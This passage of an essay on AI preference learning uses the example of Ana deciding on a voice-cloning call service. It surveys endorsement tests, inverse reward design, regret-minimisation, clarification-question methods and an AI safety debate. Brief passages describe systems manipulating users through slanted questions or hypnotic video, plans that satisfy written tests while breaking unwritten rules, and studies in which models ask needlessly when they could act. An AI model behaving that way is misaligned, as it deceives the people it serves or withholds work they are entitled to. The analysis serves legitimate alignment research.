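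But a limit on size doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A limit of 2 would also stop the assistant from correcting a serious misunderstanding, and a limit of 4 would allow a good deal of propaganda. Epistemic integrity helps when the good and bad changes differ in accuracy, but not when one accurate article dwells on Ana's mother's lonely evenings and another on how it feels to be called by a machine. Either article could change Ana's mind, and we need a standard for good change to say which change would be an improvement.

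Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their approach can't settle the answer without a view about which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. They aim to make designers state such choices openly. This improves on current practice, because people can't argue about a limit that nobody has written down, but someone still has to choose the standard.

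### Better tests of endorsement

Researchers can measure how much a system has influenced someone's answer without agreeing on which influences are good. One way is to record the person's judgement before showing them the prediction. Otherwise, Ana might read "you would accept the service" and conclude that she had always thought so, much as people in choice blindness experiments defended choices they had not made. The record should include her reasons and the trade-offs she would accept, such as how many of her visits the calls could replace.

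Asking people early also influences them, because the question may create a preference and they may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Researchers can check for this by asking only half of the participants beforehand and comparing the two groups' answers at the end.

A change between the two answers could also have other causes, such as a news story or more time to think. Random assignment can separate these from the system's influence. Suppose researchers tell a random half of a group that a system predicts they would accept the voice service, and tell the rest that it predicts they would refuse. Most people in each half agree with the prediction they saw, 80% in the first and 70% in the second. This means 80% of the first half would accept the service but only 30% of the second would, so the answers of at least half the participants depend on which prediction they saw. If the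 predictions had no influence, the two rates of agreement would add up to about 100%, but here they add up to 150%.

Because this design gives some people false predictions, it is better suited to imaginary choices, with the deception explained afterwards, than to real decisions, such as one about a participant's mother. A gentler version shows some people the system's actual prediction and shows others no prediction.

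Retesting people later, without the system present, shows whether their approval lasts. Lyu and colleagues' schedule is a good model, though new or reworded cases would make it harder for people to repeat remembered answers. Retesting identifies people who agreed only to please the system or finish the task. It can't distinguish learning from lasting manipulation, since the effects of both persist. For example, many of the people in Lyu and colleagues' first study would have stood by their new moral views two weeks later.

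Hearing the opposing case helps with this problem because it can supply what a one-sided conversation left out. In Lyu and colleagues' study, each participant discussed the dilemmas with a model that argued from only one moral theory. A stronger test would have participants hear both sides, in random order, before giving a final answer. If people mostly agree with whichever side they heard last, their endorsement is weak evidence of what they want. It is much stronger evidence if the order doesn't change their answers.

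The two sides also need to be about equally persuasive. Ana's brother may be much less persuasive than an AI system designed to get her to sign up. A second system could argue his side, but the two systems might overlook the same things, especially if the same company built both.

An assistant can't randomly assign Ana to two groups, but it can still use much of this approach. Before offering a prediction, it could ask her to write down her view of the voice service and her reasons. It could also help her brother make his case as well as he can. She could then listen to some sample calls and answer again a month later. If her answer changed, she could compare her two sets of reasons and judge whether she had learned something about the service or had only got used to the idea.

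## What should a system do when several extrapolations fit equally well?

Testing Ana's endorsement properly could take a month, but an assistant may have to act sooner. Suppose the company's offer expires tonight. Ana's record fits two utility functions equally well, one based on how many hours of company her mother has and the other on how many hours Ana and her mother spend together. The assistant can sign her up, leave her visits as they are, or ask her.

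### Ana's choice as a decision

The table treats the two functions as equally likely and, for now, ignores the burden of asking. Regret is again how far a result falls short of the best one available.

| Action | If she values company | If she values time together | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Use the voice service | 14 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
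| Find out first, then choose | 14 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Without more information, a system that maximises the average picks the service, and one that maximises the worst case picks a visit. Finding out first is worth 9 on average, 2 more than the service, so asking is worthwhile if it takes Ana less effort than one visit, which is also valued at 2.

The value of asking depends on p, the probability that Ana values company. It is 4(1 − p) when p is above 2/7 and 10p when p is below. It peaks at about 2.9 when p is 2/7, where the service and a visit have the same average. The assistant is more uncertain about Ana at even odds, but her answer is then less likely to change what the assistant does.

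Asking is also worth less if her answer is unreliable. If she is right 80% of the time, asking is worth only 0.6. Below about 71%, it is worth nothing, because the service still has the higher average even after she says no. Few people would want an assistant to override a refusal for that reason, since Ana's "no" is her decision as well as evidence of what she wants.

Another problem with averaging is that it assumes the two functions share a scale. Suppose we multiply every score in the second function by 4 and divide its β by 4. The function still predicts the same choices, but a visit is now worth 16 if Ana values time together. The visit's average rises to 10, above the service's 7. Any multiplier above 2.5 reverses both this result and the comparison of regrets. The original numbers assume that a unit of effort bothers Ana equally under both functions, which is sensible, but we can't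 confirm it from her choices.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Suppose Ana once told the assistant to get her mother as much company as possible for the effort involved. Taken literally, this means choosing the service, but Ana said it when she was her mother's only company.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to handle such instructions. They treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that

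P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in the designer's setting),

where the average is over the behaviour that the stated reward would produce there. A larger β means the designer is better at writing reward functions.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function for maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava. Her function doesn't cover lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through. Because the original maps had no lava, a true reward that penalised lava would have scored every route on them the same as one that ignored it. Alice would have been equally likely to write her function in either case, so the robot should stay uncertain about lava.

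Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then had the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it still considered possible. In simulations on small grids, it usually avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to fit a weighted sum of the raw measurements to behaviour planned from those labels, which made it harder to work out where its reward estimates were uncertain.

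Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, and the choice of that point can change which option wins. Measured against doing nothing, a visit is worth at least 4 to Ana and the service at least 0, so the visit wins. Measured against the service, a visit is worth either −10 or +4, so its worst case is −10 and the service, which is 0 by definition, wins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several reference points. They got the best results by measuring from the robot's typical experience on the training maps, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. For Ana, the typical experience would be an ordinary week with a visit, and measuring from that again favours visiting.

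The method's obvious drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If Ana does value company for its own sake, she loses 10 every week because the system is cautious, and she may never find out.

### Limiting regret

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead consider every reward function that fits the feedback, and have the system choose the action whose largest possible loss across them is smallest. For planning, they define loss as regret. This removes the reference-point problem, because the system compares each option with the best one available under the same reward function.

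Under this rule, the assistant picks the service for Ana, since its largest regret is 4 and a visit's is 10. The rule counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so it is less likely to reject new options. If the assistant can vary its choice from week to week, using the service in five weeks out of seven lowers the largest average regret to about 2.9.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their approach with a simulated person who values three objects along a road. From six pieces of feedback, the system has to estimate how strongly this person prefers one way of driving to another. The true answer is 0.39, but the feedback fits anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The system therefore chooses the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. If it had picked an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback, as most existing methods do, it could have been off by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so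 the feedback did not establish which way of driving the person preferred. A robust method can report this and show that it needs more feedback.

This method also has the problem of scale. Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to between 0 and 1 at each step, which makes losses comparable by assumption. Both it and inverse reward design protect people only against possibilities the system has considered. If Ana would hate the idea of a machine using her voice, and neither function accounts for that, the service's true regret could be far more than 4.

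### Making questions part of the goal

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant scores well only by doing what the person wants, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections without a separate rule requiring it to.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapted this idea to assistants based on language models. Their method, REVOIR, works in three steps:

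1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better it could act after each answer.
3. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts.

This is the calculation in Ana's table with estimated numbers. In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

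In a second set of tasks, assistants answered ambiguous questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with versions that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, these versions were about as accurate as REVOIR when their first answer was final, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They could ask about uncertainty that made little difference to the answer.

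REVOIR also asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ana's example shows why. Over ten weeks, asking at the start is worth 20 if the assistant would otherwise use the service throughout, but only 2 if Ana would correct a mistake after the first week, because the assistant would get the other nine weeks right anyway. This assumes a bad week does no lasting harm, but if the first call frightened her mother, cancelling the service would not undo that.

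REVOIR plans only one question ahead, and both experiments used language models to simulate users. Real people may ignore a question, answer a different one or become annoyed. A system also has to estimate how much each question burdens the user, and if its estimate is too low, its calculations can favor asking about everything.

### Do agents ask when they should?

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer them. Giving the models relevant documents made their answers more accurate but made them even less likely to ask.

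More reasoning does not necessarily help. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, the model asked very few clarifying questions. They suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem. The researchers gave models 4,320 constructed tasks, such as choosing a flat for a group of people, and used exact solvers to work out the right response. Under their rule, a system should act if some option is acceptable under every possible preference. It should ask only if each possible preference allows an acceptable option but no single option is acceptable under all of them. If no option meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

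GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time. It made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it already had enough information to act, and Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on such tasks. So both models mostly erred by asking, or by proposing to change the requirements, when they could have acted.

The prompts probably explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues listed asking as one of the possible responses, whereas a model answering an ordinary question has to think of it. Wording also mattered within their study, which tested GPT-6-Astra on pairs of similar tasks where it should act on one but not the other. It got both right in 77% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98% when the instructions spelled out what each response had to contain. This suggests that instructions can partly adjust a model's tendency to ask too much or too little, at least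 on tasks with clear rules.

Their rule suggests another option for Ana. Suppose she can use the service and keep visiting. Her mother then gets ten hours of company, three of them with Ana, at a cost of 2. This scores 18 if Ana values company and 4 if she values time together. No other option scores higher under either function, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. But this option is no longer safe if we add a third function, under which Ana minds having her voice copied. An assistant whose list of possible functions is too short can easily conclude that it doesn't need to ask when it does.

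### When the person has no answer yet

All these methods depend on Ana being able to answer. If she has never distinguished company from her own presence, asking may lead her to construct a preference rather than report one she already had.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) studied a milder version of this problem in shopping. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation before answering. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

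The researchers then built a benchmark in which simulated shoppers can consider a feature only after the agent introduces it in a suitable way. Five models from before the current generation talked to these shoppers and recommended clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. When it had to learn them through conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in any category. The models typically asked seven to nine questions per conversation but hardly ever explained anything.

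A sample call would probably help Ana more than another question about how much she values company, but it would also influence her. In the sweater study, Saracay and colleagues counted help as successful if the person then gave any preference, and did not check whether different examples would have led to a different one. Their simulated shoppers each have a correct item to find, but Ana may have no such answer. The assistant should therefore show her both good and bad calls, and treat what she says afterwards as provisional.

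### Does a system need to extrapolate everything?

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a powerful AI system must know how to extrapolate human values to be safe, and that knowing this is almost enough. Any system that acts in the world has side effects, and it needs human values to determine which ones matter. For example, its actions might slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would move far less mass, so a system that minimised physical impact might kill everyone to cancel out the shift. A powerful system also has to judge situations beyond human experience, if only to avoid them.

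Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks a system can manage with much less. He compares two requests that Alice could make of a personal assistant. She could ask it to help as much as possible, avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt. Or she could ask it to work out her preferences completely and satisfy them as fully as possible in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes considers the first request feasible and the second extremely hard, and a mistake with the second would be more dangerous.

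Byrnes's proposed system would learn from many examples what people widely regard as normal and uncontroversial. It would reject any plan that looked even slightly destructive, unwelcome to its supervisor or likely to change its own motives. If no plan passed, it would do nothing and consult the supervisor. To stop the system from slanting its questions, Byrnes suggests that it could send a record of its internal state for people to inspect instead of choosing the wording itself.

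Armstrong and Gorman reply that a system can achieve normal-looking results by abnormal means. For example, it might make an ordinary explanatory video whose colours happen to hypnotise one particular viewer. Another participant in the debate warned that a system searching for plans that pass a written list of tests will tend to find ones that break rules nobody wrote down, which is the same overoptimisation problem that arises with a reward model.

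Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, would rely more on asking. His system would behave like a well-motivated human assistant, explaining the options and their consequences and letting the person choose. If it could predict that the order of its questions would determine the answer, it would ask how the person wanted it to ask. If that failed too, it could choose at random or take an average. Armstrong and Gorman object that a system needs to understand human values to know when a question matters. A robot's question "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually pointless, but it matters when there is a cat between the robot and the wall.

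The two sides are closer than they first appear. Armstrong and Gorman accept that a system need not start with all of human values if it can work out more as needed. Shah accepts that any safe system will know a good deal about human values, and notes that even GPT-3 did. Carlsmith has since defended a position near Byrnes's in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He argues that the goal should be systems that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves more room for error. His main concern is whether a system rejects opportunities to go rogue, not what it would ultimately want for the world.

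### An option with no normal behaviour

The voice service is a fair test of these proposals because people have no settled custom for it. It resembles both the normal practice of arranging care for a parent and the abnormal one of impersonating someone on the phone. Byrnes's system would probably classify the service as doubtful, leave the visits as they are and consult Ana. Shah's would describe the service to her and ask. Both responses are good as long as Ana is available and the delay doesn't leave her mother worse off. Armstrong and Gorman's system might know better which facts to mention, but it would also need to ask, because the two utility functions would still fit Ana's record equally well.

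Now suppose that Ana accepted an honest version of the service a year ago and is in a coma after a car accident. The subscription ends on Friday. If it renews automatically, doing nothing lets a machine keep calling her mother in Ana's voice while Ana is unconscious. If it doesn't, doing nothing ends the calls when her mother may need them most. The effect of doing nothing therefore depends on a billing setting, and neither outcome is normal. Byrnes recognised that inaction is sometimes dangerous, as when a system drives a car or runs an electricity grid, and would keep early systems out of such situations. But an assistant can end up in one without anyone planning it.

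The system has to extrapolate here, which supports Armstrong and Gorman, but that doesn't determine how it should extrapolate. If Ana accepted the calls because she wanted her mother to have company, they should probably continue. If she accepted them only as an addition to her own visits, they might now seem grotesque to her.

The system can still avoid settling the whole question. It could tell Ana's mother and brother what is about to happen, ask her mother whether she wants the calls, and renew for one month instead of a year. It could use a different voice in the meantime. It would have been better to ask Ana, when she signed up, what should happen to the calls if she were ever unable to answer.
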